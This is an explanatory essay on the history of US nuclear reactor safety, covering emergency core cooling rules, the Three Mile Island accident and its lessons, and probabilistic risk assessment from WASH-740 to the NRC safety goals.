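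By then the AEC had announced a general hearing, which began in January 1972. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) lists the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four reactor manufacturers, a consortium of eighteen utilities, and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. The hearing board's members were AEC employees. According to *Seventies*, from the same online history as *The Commercial Demand is Born*, the hearing took 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages. The dispute over this one kind of accident involved some fifteen technical parameters. Finlayson tried to evaluate them independently in *Assessment of emergency core cooling system effectiveness for light water nuclear power*.

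The final rule, which the AEC published in January 1974, lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F. It also added a limit on oxidation, so that at no point could more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness react with steam. A temperature limit alone was not enough because, as the Oak Ridge results show, cladding can turn brittle after a short time at a high temperature or a long time at a lower one. The depth of oxidation depends on both temperature and time. Appendix K of the rule specified the cautious assumptions that manufacturers had to use in their calculations.

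*Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution Toward Fuel Fragmentation* (Armstrong, Pacheco Duarte and colleagues, 2026) explains that the temperature and oxidation limits were stand-ins for the real aim of keeping the core in a shape that water could still cool. The rule also states that aim as a separate requirement, partly to guard against unforeseen kinds of failure. That was sensible, though engineers can check a temperature much more easily than they can rule out unforeseen failures. Armstrong and colleagues think the requirement still matters because US companies now want to keep fuel in reactors for longer, and fuel kept in longer can break into fragments and spill out of burst cladding.

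Reactors kept running during the hearings. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader and others asked the AEC to shut down twenty plants or reduce their power, arguing that the interim criteria did not ensure effective cooling. The AEC refused, saying that the law required "reasonable assurance" and not a guarantee. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), reasoning that the agency could hardly hold a hearing on improving its rules if it had to close plants whenever a witness criticized them. That is a fair point, but it does not show that the rules were strict enough. Finding that out required testing emergency cooling in a working reactor.

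### What LOFT found

LOFT ran its first loss-of-coolant test with a nuclear core in December 1978, almost five years after the final rule. Its designers had sized the water volumes and pipe openings in proportion to power, so it represented a 3,000-megawatt reactor at one-sixtieth scale. By the end of 1982, researchers had run 43 tests, with and without nuclear fuel, covering large and small breaks and other kinds of accident.

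*Seventies* reports that the large-break tests showed the Appendix K calculations were conservative, meaning they made the accident look worse than it was. This is much better evidence than Semiscale because it came from a working reactor built as a scale model of a commercial plant. It counts against the Union of Concerned Scientists' claim that emergency cooling would probably fail, at least for large breaks. The AEC's engineers had been about right, but they could not prove it when the AEC licensed the plants. Even after the tests, the sixtyfold difference in scale left some doubt about full-size reactors.

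The LOFT results also applied only to accidents in which the emergency equipment ran as designed. Regulators could not use them to estimate how often pumps would fail or operators would turn them off. Regulators also knew little more than the Ergen task force had known in 1967 about what would follow if that happened and the core melted. According to the NRC, a substantial research program on such accidents did not begin until the 1980s.

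## Three Mile Island, 1979

The second reactor at Three Mile Island, in the Susquehanna River near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, entered commercial service in December 1978, the month of LOFT's first test with a nuclear core. Babcock & Wilcox made the reactor, a pressurized-water design of about 2,770 thermal megawatts. Three months later it began to lose cooling water through a small leak. The emergency cooling started on time, but the operators turned most of it off.

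President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which published its findings that October in *The Need for Change* (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979). The NRC paid for a separate inquiry under the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, who reported in January 1980. Neither group knew how much of the core had melted, because nobody looked inside the reactor vessel until 1982.

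### The first sixteen hours

In a pressurized-water reactor, the water that cools the core passes through steam generators, where it boils water in a separate loop. The steam drives the turbine. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, workers trying to clear a clogged filter accidentally stopped the flow of water in this second loop.

| Time since the flow stopped | What happened | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
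| Seconds | The turbine shuts down, a relief valve opens to release pressure, and the control rods drop | All worked |
| 13 seconds | The relief valve should close but sticks open | Failed, and a panel light misled the operators |
| Under 1 minute | Backup pumps start, but closed valves block their water | Disabled until an operator opened the valves at 8 minutes |
| 2 minutes | High-pressure emergency cooling starts | Worked |
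| About 5 minutes | Operators stop one emergency pump and cut back the other | Overridden |
| 73 to 100 minutes | Operators stop the four main coolant pumps | Overridden |
| 142 minutes | Operators close a second valve in the relief line | Worked, and ended the leak |
| About 200 minutes | Operators restore strong emergency cooling | Worked, but after much of the core had melted |
| About 225 minutes | Molten material pours onto the bottom of the reactor vessel | The vessel held |
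| 9 hours 50 minutes | Hydrogen burns inside the containment building | The building held, and its water sprays came on |
| Nearly 16 hours | A main coolant pump runs again | Steady cooling resumed |

Morone and Woodhouse describe a backup pump taking over the second loop, but they don't mention that closed valves blocked water from the backup pumps. Someone had probably left the valves closed after a test two days earlier, so one maintenance mistake disabled several pumps meant to back each other up. The delay in supplying water had little effect on the core, but it took up the operators' attention.

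The relief valve mattered far more. Its light on the control panel showed only whether power was reaching the mechanism that opened it. When the power went off, the light went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, a sign of escaping steam, but the valve had been leaking slightly for weeks and the operators were used to hot readings.

They also had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel. They judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tall tank connected to the cooling loop that normally holds water with a cushion of steam on top. That level is a good guide if the rest of the loop is full. But the open relief valve was at the top of the tank. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the loop began to boil, and the steam pushed water up toward the valve, so the gauge read high while the reactor was losing water.

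Instructors had taught the operators never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without the steam cushion a small disturbance could raise the pressure sharply and damage the pipes. So when the water level climbed, the operators cut back the emergency pumps and began to drain water. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons escaped through the valve, more than a third of the water in the system. The pumps could have supplied about 100,000 gallons in that time if the operators had left them alone.

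The main coolant pumps were still driving a mixture of steam and water through the core, which was enough to cool it. As the share of steam grew, the pumps began to shake, and the operators stopped them to avoid damaging them. After the last pump stopped, the steam and water separated, and the top of the core was soon above the water.

A supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift suggested closing the second valve in the relief line. According to Morone and Woodhouse, the operators then flooded the core but took almost another hour to restore strong emergency cooling, and much of the damage to the core happened in that hour. Henrie and Postma (1987) calculated in *Lessons Learned from Hydrogen Generation and Burning During the TMI-2 Event* that hot zirconium reacting with steam produced about 460 kilograms of hydrogen, about 400 of them between 6:12 and 7:00 a.m.

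Producing 400 kilograms of hydrogen consumes about 9 tonnes of zirconium and releases about 59 gigajoules of heat, an average of 20 megawatts over 48 minutes. Decay heat at the time was about 31 megawatts by the fifth-root approximation, so the burning cladding added about two-thirds as much heat as decay was producing. By the end, about 45 percent of the zirconium in the core had reacted, compared with the 1 percent allowed by the AEC's emergency cooling rule.

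The hydrogen passed into the containment building and mixed with the air until it averaged just under 8 percent. At 1:50 p.m. it caught fire, and the flame crossed the building in about 12 seconds. Steam had never raised the pressure above 5 pounds per square inch, but the burn raised it to about 29. The building was designed for 65, and Henrie and Postma concluded that the burn had not seriously threatened it. If all the zirconium had reacted, it would have produced about 1,000 kilograms of hydrogen, and crude scaling from the actual burn gives a pressure of around 90 pounds per square inch. The building might have survived even that, since studies found that it could withstand much more than its design pressure.

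People who saw the spike on the pressure chart first took it for electrical noise.

### What engineers found in the reactor vessel

*Three Mile Island* (Rubin and Beckjord, 1994) reports that at least 45 percent of the core, or 62 tonnes, melted in the accident, and that about 19 tonnes of it flowed to the bottom of the vessel. In the months after the accident, many engineers thought that most of the damage was to the cladding and very little to the fuel pellets. In 1982 engineers lowered a camera into the vessel, and they eventually measured a cavity of 9.3 cubic meters where the top of the core had been. Later work established how much of the core had melted.

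Morone and Woodhouse, writing while this was still coming out, called the melting of the fuel a matter of debate and pointed out that uranium dioxide has a very high melting point. But molten zirconium dissolves the fuel at a much lower temperature, so the high melting point gave less protection than it seems to. A government scientist estimated in 1986 that only 5 to 10 percent of the fuel had melted outright, at 5,100°F, and that perhaps another 60 percent had begun to liquefy at 3,050°F (Los Angeles Times, *70% of TMI Core Melted in Accident, Scientist Estimates*).

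It took eight to ten years after the accident to discover that the bottom of the vessel, which was steel 13.7 centimeters thick, could have failed. To find out how close it came, an international project cut samples from it in 1990. Rubin and Beckjord report that in one patch, about a meter across, the inner surface had reached nearly 1,100°C. Elsewhere the steel had generally stayed below 727°C. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) says the project found no sign that the bottom had sagged significantly. It also says the bed of debris had provided extra surface for cooling.

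These findings weaken the case for the plant's safety in some ways and strengthen it in others. Morone and Woodhouse relied on analyses in which restoring water by any means would have stopped the melting. In the later reconstruction, the crust around the molten pool broke after emergency water had been added, and 19 tonnes ran to the bottom of the vessel. The analyses had also allowed "dozens of hours" for fuel to get through the vessel and the containment floor. The fuel never got through the vessel, so that figure was never tested, but it reached the bottom of the vessel in under four hours. Rogovin's group had estimated that much of the fuel would have begun to melt if the relief line had stayed open for another 30 to 60 minutes, but much of it melted without that extra time.

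Morone and Woodhouse also expected the operators to notice a worsening accident, because there would be more signs of it. But there were already plenty of signs, including readings above 2,000°F from some thermometers in the core, which engineers at the plant dismissed as faulty.

The accident was a more severe test than Morone and Woodhouse knew, and the outer barriers passed it. The reactor vessel held, even though the AEC's plans for a core melt had relied little on it. Because the vessel stopped the melted fuel before it could reach the floor of the containment building, the accident tested the building only against steam and hydrogen. It did not show whether a large melted core would break the building, as the AEC had feared in 1967.

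### The radiation dose and the bill

About two million people lived within 50 miles of the plant. Official estimates put their average dose at around 1 millirem (a thousandth of a rem), about 1 percent of what they received from natural sources in a year. Nobody outside the plant is thought to have received more than 100 millirem. The combined dose was therefore about 2,000 person-rem. Under a standard assumption of one cancer death per 2,000 person-rem, that would cause about one eventual death.

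Some researchers dispute the dose estimates. Steve Wing and colleagues argued in 1997 that cancer patterns downwind implied much higher doses. But Evelyn Talbott and colleagues, who followed about 32,000 nearby residents for twenty years, reported in 2003 that they had found no consistent evidence of deaths from radiation, a result that makes very large doses unlikely.

The plant released about 15 curies of iodine-131. The AEC's 1962 siting method would have predicted about 200,000 curies for a reactor of this size with an intact containment building, or 13,000 times as much. The method assumed that a quarter of the iodine would stay in the air, but at Three Mile Island most of it dissolved in the water. Much of the radioactive gas that escaped had bypassed the containment building. Pipes carried contaminated reactor water to an ordinary building next door, where the gas leaked out.

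The NRC had required evacuation plans only for the low population zone, which at this plant reached two miles. Two days into the accident, the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. About 144,000 people left the area. The NRC soon required plans out to about ten miles. Several reviews also proposed returning to remote siting or requiring core catchers, but the NRC did neither.

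The reactor had been in commercial use for three months when the accident happened. The cleanup lasted until 1993 and cost about $973 million, more than the reactor had cost to build. Workers had to deal with 700,000 gallons of radioactive water and invent tools for removing the fuel by remote control, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. A small fraction of the fuel is still there.

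### Ready for the largest break

The AEC and then the NRC had assumed that if a plant could cope with a complete break of its largest pipe, it could cope with any smaller leak. The President's Commission called this assumption a major flaw in the whole approach to safety.

The assumption was mostly right about the equipment, since the emergency pumps had ample capacity for a leak the size of a stuck valve, but it was wrong about the operators. After a large break, the pressure collapses within seconds and the equipment has to respond automatically, before anyone can interfere. A small leak unfolds over hours, and operators have to work out what is happening from instruments that may mislead them. They also have time to turn equipment off. Small faults are also much more common than broken main pipes, and the government had flagged small leaks in its 1975 risk study.

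Regulators had paid little attention to operators because they thought leaving operators out of the analysis was cautious. Roger Mattson, a senior NRC safety official, told the President's Commission that people had seen the operator as "a force for good". They reasoned that if the equipment alone could control an accident, an operator could only help. This is true if the operator does nothing or does the right thing, but these operators disabled the emergency cooling in response to a gauge reading.

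The President's Commission found the operators' training greatly deficient and the written procedures confusing enough to lead them to act as they did. It also thought the regulations had become so long and complicated that companies equated compliance with safety. This was a drawback of relying on prevention, since engineers had spent years on the large pipe break and could not put that effort into anything else.

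### The warning from Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, on September 24, 1977, another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, had gone through almost the same sequence. The second loop lost its water, the relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. After about 20 minutes they realized that the relief valve was open, and they closed the second valve in the line.

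The core was undamaged, largely because the reactor had been running at 9 percent of full power. By the fifth-root approximation, its decay heat after 20 minutes was about 4 megawatts, compared with about 46 megawatts at Three Mile Island.

Bert Dunn, a senior engineer at the manufacturer, wrote in February 1978 that the same mistake at full power could have uncovered the core. He strongly urged the company to tell operators not to cut off emergency cooling so soon. The customer service department worried that his instructions might lead operators to fill the pressurizer completely. It referred the question to another department, which left it unresolved, and thirteen months after Dunn's memo no plant had received new instructions.

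Other people had noticed parts of the problem. A relief valve had stuck open at the Beznau plant in Switzerland in 1974. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had worked out that the pressurizer level could mislead operators during a small leak, and Babcock & Wilcox received his analysis in 1978. The NRC had investigated Davis-Besse but had not warned other plants about what the operators did there. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, pressed his concerns about Davis-Besse until two commissioners met with him, six days before the accident.

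The memo described an event that had already happened in the company's own type of reactor, and predicted what would follow at higher power. That was reason to single it out from the many memos a manufacturer receives, although the right one is easier to pick out in hindsight. The protections had worked at Davis-Besse, but nobody at the company or the NRC was responsible for making sure that lessons from one plant reached the others, and staff at other plants learned nothing from the event.

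### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 to share such experience and to inspect one another's plants. The NRC opened its own office to analyze operating data and put Michelson in charge.

INPO sends teams of experienced people from other plants to watch how a plant runs, and then rates it. It shows the ratings to company executives but does not publish them. *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* (Blandford and May, 2012) regards this as a good balance between openness and privacy, because operators can admit problems without public embarrassment. The companies had a strong reason to cooperate, since another bad accident at any plant could have closed every plant. Insurers also considered the ratings when setting premiums.

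US reactors went from producing less than 60 percent of their potential output around 1980 to about 90 percent by the early 2000s. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, along with new simulators, better procedures and a lot of money, but nobody can separate the effects. The system also has gaps. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the pressure. Other plants had reported similar leaks, and the company had put off an inspection.

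Blandford and May found that the industry more often adopted lessons that also helped a plant run efficiently, such as using standard operating procedures. Companies were less likely to make changes, such as building flood defenses, that meant spending money immediately to guard against an uncertain disaster.

### Forgiving, normal or badly run?

Morone and Woodhouse called the accident's implications ambiguous. They argued that it showed reactors were extremely tolerant of errors, because nobody nearby suffered serious physical harm despite mistakes in design, maintenance and operation. That needs qualifying, because only the plant's last two barriers held, and the operators had some luck with the valve, the vessel and the amount of hydrogen. They also argued that the accident undermined the strategy of preventing every core melt, since nobody had foreseen this sequence of events. That is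 too generous to the industry, because Dunn had more or less foreseen it.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, even with better management. A system is complex, in his sense, if failures can combine in ways that designers did not expect and operators cannot see. It is tightly coupled if one event follows another quickly, with little slack in which to recover. He called such accidents normal because they come from the nature of the system, though they may be rare. More safety devices add more parts that can interact. Perrow also argued that these systems place conflicting demands on an organization, because operators need freedom to deal with surprises in a complex system but strict central control in a tightly coupled one. He concluded that the country should abandon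 nuclear power.

The control room on March 28 fits this description well. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the gauge, the light and the training all misled the operators. Perrow was right that most of their choices looked like blunders only afterward.

The accident fits Perrow's theory less well in other respects. Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, questioned in a 2001 article whether Three Mile Island was a normal accident, and stressed the ignored warnings and poor management. An engineer had described such an accident a year earlier, so the interaction was not incomprehensible. The coupling was not very tight either, since the operators had more than an hour and a half before the core was in serious trouble, and those at Davis-Besse had found their leak in 20 minutes. Perrow could answer that organizations always lose some warnings. That may be true,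 but his argument would then rest on how organizations behave rather than on complexity and coupling.

A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, all of which ran dangerous systems with very few accidents. These organizations trained constantly, rewarded people for reporting mistakes and had people as well as machines back each other up. They also found a way around Perrow's trap. Carrier crews followed the chain of command in quiet periods, but in busy ones authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank.

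Three Mile Island is not evidence against this high-reliability school, because the plant did few of these things in 1979. But the school's findings are hard to extend to core melts. A carrier crew lands aircraft thousands of times and learns from each landing, while hardly any reactor crew has faced a core melt outside a simulator. The researchers also chose organizations with good records, so they could not easily tell which habits produced them. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both views by studying US nuclear weapons. He found enough close calls, and enough reluctance to report them, to side mainly with Perrow.

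The operating record suggests that reactors became safer but doesn't come close to proving it. Large US reactors had run for very roughly 450 reactor-years by 1979, with one core melt, and have run for more than 4,000 since with none. But if the chance of a melt had never changed, a single melt would still fall in the first tenth of the record about one time in ten. The better evidence for the high-reliability school is that minor faults also became rarer, and those happen often enough for a trend to be measured.

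On balance, poor management explains why this accident happened when it did, but Perrow gives the better reason to expect that even good managers will fail to stop some other sequence of failures. Both are reasons to want a barrier that works even if nobody understands the accident, and at Three Mile Island that barrier was the containment building.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 had no containment building over its core. A runaway chain reaction blew off the reactor's lid and destroyed the ordinary industrial building above it, and the core burned in the open for days. About half of the reactor's iodine-131 escaped, some 48 million curies, compared with about one part in five million at Three Mile Island.

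The three reactors that melted at Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, in March 2011 come in between. They had containment buildings, but much smaller ones than at Three Mile Island, where the free volume was 57,600 cubic meters. A tsunami flooded the backup generators and the electrical equipment, a common-cause failure that left the plant without most of its cooling for days. Pressure in the first reactor's containment rose well above its design pressure, and all three containments leaked. Operators had filled the containments with nitrogen to keep hydrogen from burning inside, but hydrogen leaked into the surrounding buildings and exploded there. The United Nations estimates that 2 to 8 percent of the reactors' iodine-131 reached the air.

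The three cases differ in more than containment, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. The Chernobyl reactor was of a different type and failed far more violently, and the operators at Three Mile Island got water back into the core within hours. A strong containment building seems to depend on restored cooling. It can hold back a melted core for a while, but without cooling, the pressure keeps rising until something leaks.

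Blandford and May think Fukushima had too few layers of defense against a tsunami in particular. They do not think the accident discredits defense in depth, the practice of putting several successive barriers and safety systems between a failure and a disaster. There had been a warning here too, when a storm flooded the Blayais plant in France in 1999 without causing a radioactive release. In 2008, engineers at Fukushima's owner calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 meters, nearly three times the height the plant was prepared for. Managers doubted the estimate and asked for more study before spending money on defenses.

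## Attempts to calculate the worst case and to say how safe is safe enough

Whether to spend money guarding against a rare disaster depends partly on how rare it is. During the first decade of commercial nuclear power, nobody could produce a usable estimate of how likely a reactor disaster was.

In 1953, General Electric tried to calculate the chance of a reactor disaster at Hanford, where it ran the government's plutonium reactors. Its statistics director there proposed to treat a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimate the chance of each one and combine them. The company concluded within eight months that it could not get realistic figures, according to Bartel's *WASH-1400* (2016). Its staff had trouble imagining all the ways a reactor could fail, and neither the statisticians nor the engineers knew both statistics and reactors.

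### Damage without a probability

Four years later the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) estimated the damage a major reactor accident could do, but largely left open how likely one was. Congress was considering the accident insurance that became the Price-Anderson Act, and it wanted an upper limit on what an accident could cost. The AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (1957), known as WASH-740, assumed a reactor of 500 thermal megawatts. Nuclear Monitor (2007), an anti-nuclear newsletter, places the reactor 30 miles upwind of a major city. In the worst case, half the fission products escaped. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* puts the results at up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage.

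WASH-740 called such a catastrophe extremely unlikely, but the experts consulted for it gave odds from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year, a range so wide that it hardly counts as an estimate.

In 1964 the AEC asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to redo the 1957 study for the much larger reactors that utilities were beginning to consider. The new worst case was 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage. The AEC did not publish it. Seaborg told the Joint Committee in 1965 only that the damage could be substantially greater than in the earlier report, and the working papers did not come out until 1973. The AEC had published a damage figure with no probability attached in 1957, when it wanted an insurance law, but it held back the larger one as the reactor market was taking off. That weakens the argument that it was right to withhold the new figure because,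 without a probability, it would have misled the public.

### Farmer's objection

Regulators had worked around the missing probabilities by sorting accidents into credible and incredible ones. F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, attacked this practice in *Siting Criteria: A New Approach* (1967). He saw no logical way to draw the line. An accident that regulators dismissed as incredible was often a combination of ordinary faults, such as worn parts and bad instrument readings. Three Mile Island later turned out to be a very good example. An accident they considered credible could be extremely improbable, and a clean break of a reactor's largest pipe is a fair example. The line also distorted design, because engineers had to protect fully against an accident just on the credible side but could ignore one just on the incredible side that was almost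 as likely and perhaps much worse.

Farmer wanted designers to estimate how often each accident would happen and how much iodine-131 it would release, and then to plot one against the other. Every accident had to fall below a limit line on the graph. The line was steep enough that a release ten times as large had to be about thirty times as rare, which gave the public extra protection against the biggest accidents.

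This was a better way to think about the problem, and Farmer's criticism of the word "credible" seems unanswerable to me. But his graph needed accident frequencies, and in 1967 those were mostly guesses.

### How a fault tree works

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate the risks of reactor accidents. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, AEC officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. Stephen Hanauer, by then a technical adviser at the AEC, found Rasmussen's plan persuasive, but the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* records that he wondered whether they dared to attempt it yet. About sixty people worked on the study for three years, at a cost of about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission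 published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also called WASH-1400.

The Reactor Safety Study was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant. Such an assessment estimates the chance of an accident from the chances of the failures that lead to it. Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a problem, such as a leak, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backward to the faults that could cause it. Engineers on the Minuteman missile program had used fault trees before the nuclear industry did.

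Here is a small one, with invented numbers. A reactor has two emergency pumps, and either can cool the core after a small leak. A pump is useless if it fails to start (a chance of 0.010), if the valve on its line sticks (0.004) or if it is out of service for maintenance (0.006). Any one of these is enough, so the chances add, to about 0.02. The core goes without water only if both pumps are useless. If their failures are independent, those chances multiply:

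0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

If small leaks happen once in 1,000 reactor-years, a leak with no emergency water happens once in 2.5 million.

Now suppose that one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables every pump at once, such as a technician making the same mistake on all of them. That adds a 0.002 chance of losing all the pumps together, which adding more pumps would not reduce.

| Number of pumps | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with the shared cause |
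|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0023 |
| 3 | 0.000008 | 0.0020 |

With two pumps, the shared cause makes the accident about six times as likely. With three, simply multiplying the pumps' failure probabilities underestimates the risk by a factor of 250, and the third pump adds almost no protection.

It is hard to find out how often failures happen together. Where Rasmussen's team had no data, it sometimes took the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between the probability if the failures were completely independent and the probability if they were completely dependent. For the two pumps here, that would be the square root of 0.0004 × 0.02, or about 0.0028. That figure is not absurd, but the choice of midpoint isn't based on any data about pumps.

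While the team was revising its draft, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama provided a real example of a shared cause of failure. In March 1975 a worker there used a candle to look for air leaks where electrical cables passed through a wall, and set fire to the foam sealing the gap. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled the emergency core cooling of one reactor. Operators kept that core covered with water by using a pump meant for the control rods.

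### One in 20,000

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an upper bound of about one in 3,300. Both estimates were higher than the one in a million that people in the industry had often quoted. The team expected most melts to do little harm outside the plant. It put the chance of an accident that killed ten or more people soon afterward at one in 3 million per reactor per year. The largest accident it considered would kill 3,300 people and had a chance of about one in a billion.

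According to the executive summary, which compared these figures with other dangers, 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteor to kill 1,000 people. The comparison counted only early deaths. In the study's own tables, an accident with a one-in-a-million chance would cause fewer than ten early deaths but also about 170 extra cancers a year, or about 5,000 if that rate continued for thirty years.

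After heavy criticism, the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, thought the basic method sound and recommended wider use of it. They could not tell whether the core melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty. They found the data thin, some of the statistics wrong, and the treatment of common-cause failures inadequate. They also doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the team claimed. They added that nobody can prove a fault tree complete, so its result is always open to revision. Rasmussen's team had conceded this, but thought that its systematic search had made a serious omission unlikely.

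Lewis and colleagues also thought that some assumptions had made accidents look too likely, and that the team had not accounted for operators' ability to improvise, as they did at Browns Ferry.

The evidence was better for the parts of the calculation than for the total. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission cited a British group that had compared predicted and observed failure rates for about fifty pieces of equipment and found that the two rates were within a factor of four of each other. Those failures happen often enough to be counted, but the total also depends on how failures combine and on whether the calculation leaves anything out.

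In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. Its staff took this as a warning to avoid the method. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later.

The study was right that small leaks posed a greater risk than large pipe breaks. It found that large breaks contributed only about a tenth of the core melt risk. Most of the rest came from small leaks and from ordinary shutdowns after which cooling failed, and human error mattered in many of the sequences. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect these findings. The ranking of small leaks above large ones could be right even if the overall estimate of one in 20,000 was badly off, because it only required small leaks to matter several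 times more.

### The NRC sets a goal

Several reviews of the accident urged the NRC to say what level of risk would be low enough, in the hope that a number would end the argument over whether each plant needed another safeguard.

The NRC proposed its safety goals in February 1982. The risk that a reactor accident would promptly kill someone living nearby should be no more than 0.1 percent of that person's risk of dying in any other accident. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from other causes. About five Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year, so the first goal allowed a yearly risk of five in 10 million. For 200 people living within a mile of a plant, that is one expected death in 10,000 years.

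Critics attacked the cancer goal, which the NRC had applied to everyone within 50 miles of a plant. Morone and Woodhouse report that this would have permitted an average of three deaths per reactor per year, or 13,500 over thirty years from 150 reactors. When the NRC adopted the goals in August 1986, it reduced the distance to 10 miles. This made the goal stricter, because people near a plant face more risk and the NRC could no longer average their risk with that of people 40 miles away. The NRC also suggested that a large release should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, and it later adopted once in 10,000 reactor-years as a benchmark for serious core damage.

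Choosing 0.1 percent was a value judgment, and comparisons with other risks could not settle it. People choose to drive and can reduce their risk by driving more carefully, while people living near a reactor can reduce theirs only by moving. Coal also kills people, but there was no agreement on how many, or on whether people had really accepted those deaths.

Morone and Woodhouse thought the safety goals had no effect on regulation, which remained as contentious as before. That was fair when they wrote but became less so. Under a rule the NRC reissued in 1988, the staff generally had to show that a new requirement for existing plants would improve safety substantially, and by enough to justify its cost, unless the plants needed it for adequate protection. The safety goals later became part of that test. Regulators could then justify not requiring another safeguard, although the justification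 rested on a calculation.

### Thirty thousand reactor-years

Experience can check such a calculation only very slowly. If accidents happen at a rate r per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in n reactor-years is about e^(−rn). That falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. So after n reactor-years without an accident, a regulator can be 95 percent confident only that

r < 3/n

Confirming a rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 reactor-years with no core melt, or 300 years with 100 reactors. If one melt happens, the requirement rises to about 47,000 reactor-years. Confirming the large-release figure of one in a million would take 3 million reactor-years with no large release, or almost 7,000 years with 440 reactors.

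In 1975 Rasmussen's team pointed to almost 2,000 reactor-years of operation, including those of military reactors, without an accident that affected the public. By this formula, that record could support only the claim that the rate of such accidents was below about one in 670 per reactor-year. That limit is thirty times the rate the team had calculated.

Power reactors around the world have now run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years. Five cores have melted in three accidents, not counting partial melts in several small early reactors, such as Fermi. Three accidents in that time is about one per 7,000 reactor-years, though the record is reasonably consistent with any true rate between about one per 2,600 and one per 24,000. The NRC's benchmark lies inside that range, so world experience cannot show whether reactors as a group have met it. The record also mixes Soviet designs with American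 ones, and reactors from the 1960s with much improved later ones.

Counting near misses is one way to learn faster. In a 1982 report for the NRC, J. W. Minarick and C. A. Kukielka went through US operating records from 1969 to 1979, picked out the events that had used up some of a plant's defenses, and estimated how likely each had been to end in severe core damage. Together, these gave a rate of 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, or 34 to 90 times Rasmussen's figure. The industry thought this much too high. Someone still has to judge how close each event came to severe core damage, and plants fixed many of the faults afterward. But the method is based on actual events, and near misses are far more common than meltdowns.

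John Downer, who studies the sociology of technology, argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that nobody can establish reliability this extreme by testing or calculation. Tests cannot run for long enough. They also differ from real use, and engineers have to decide which differences matter, using the same understanding that the test is supposed to check. (The argument over whether Semiscale's single cooling loop made its results irrelevant was a dispute of this kind.)

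Downer's main comparison is with jet airliners, which are extremely reliable. He thinks we know this because airlines fly them for tens of millions of hours a year, investigators study every crash, and manufacturers change designs slowly enough that one model's record is good evidence of how reliable the next will be. Tests did not establish this reliability in advance, and passengers died in the accidents that investigators learned from. Reactors are too few and too varied to build up a similar record, and their accidents do too much harm to be learned from in the same way.

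I find this argument convincing about the total. It doesn't rule out using the same calculations to compare designs or find weak points, which is roughly what Lewis and colleagues, and Morone and Woodhouse, recommended. But it is a reason not to omit a protection because of a calculated figure when that protection, such as distance or a containment building, would still work if the figure were wrong.

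### What the extra protection cost

Regulators had no way to verify that a plant was safe enough, so they kept adding requirements. How much these requirements contributed to the four- or fivefold rise in construction labor per kilowatt is still disputed.

In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down the cost of US plants by item. They found that more than half of the rise from 1976 to 1987 came from "soft" costs such as engineering services and supervision, rather than reactor hardware. Containment buildings more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase, because builders had also become much less productive.

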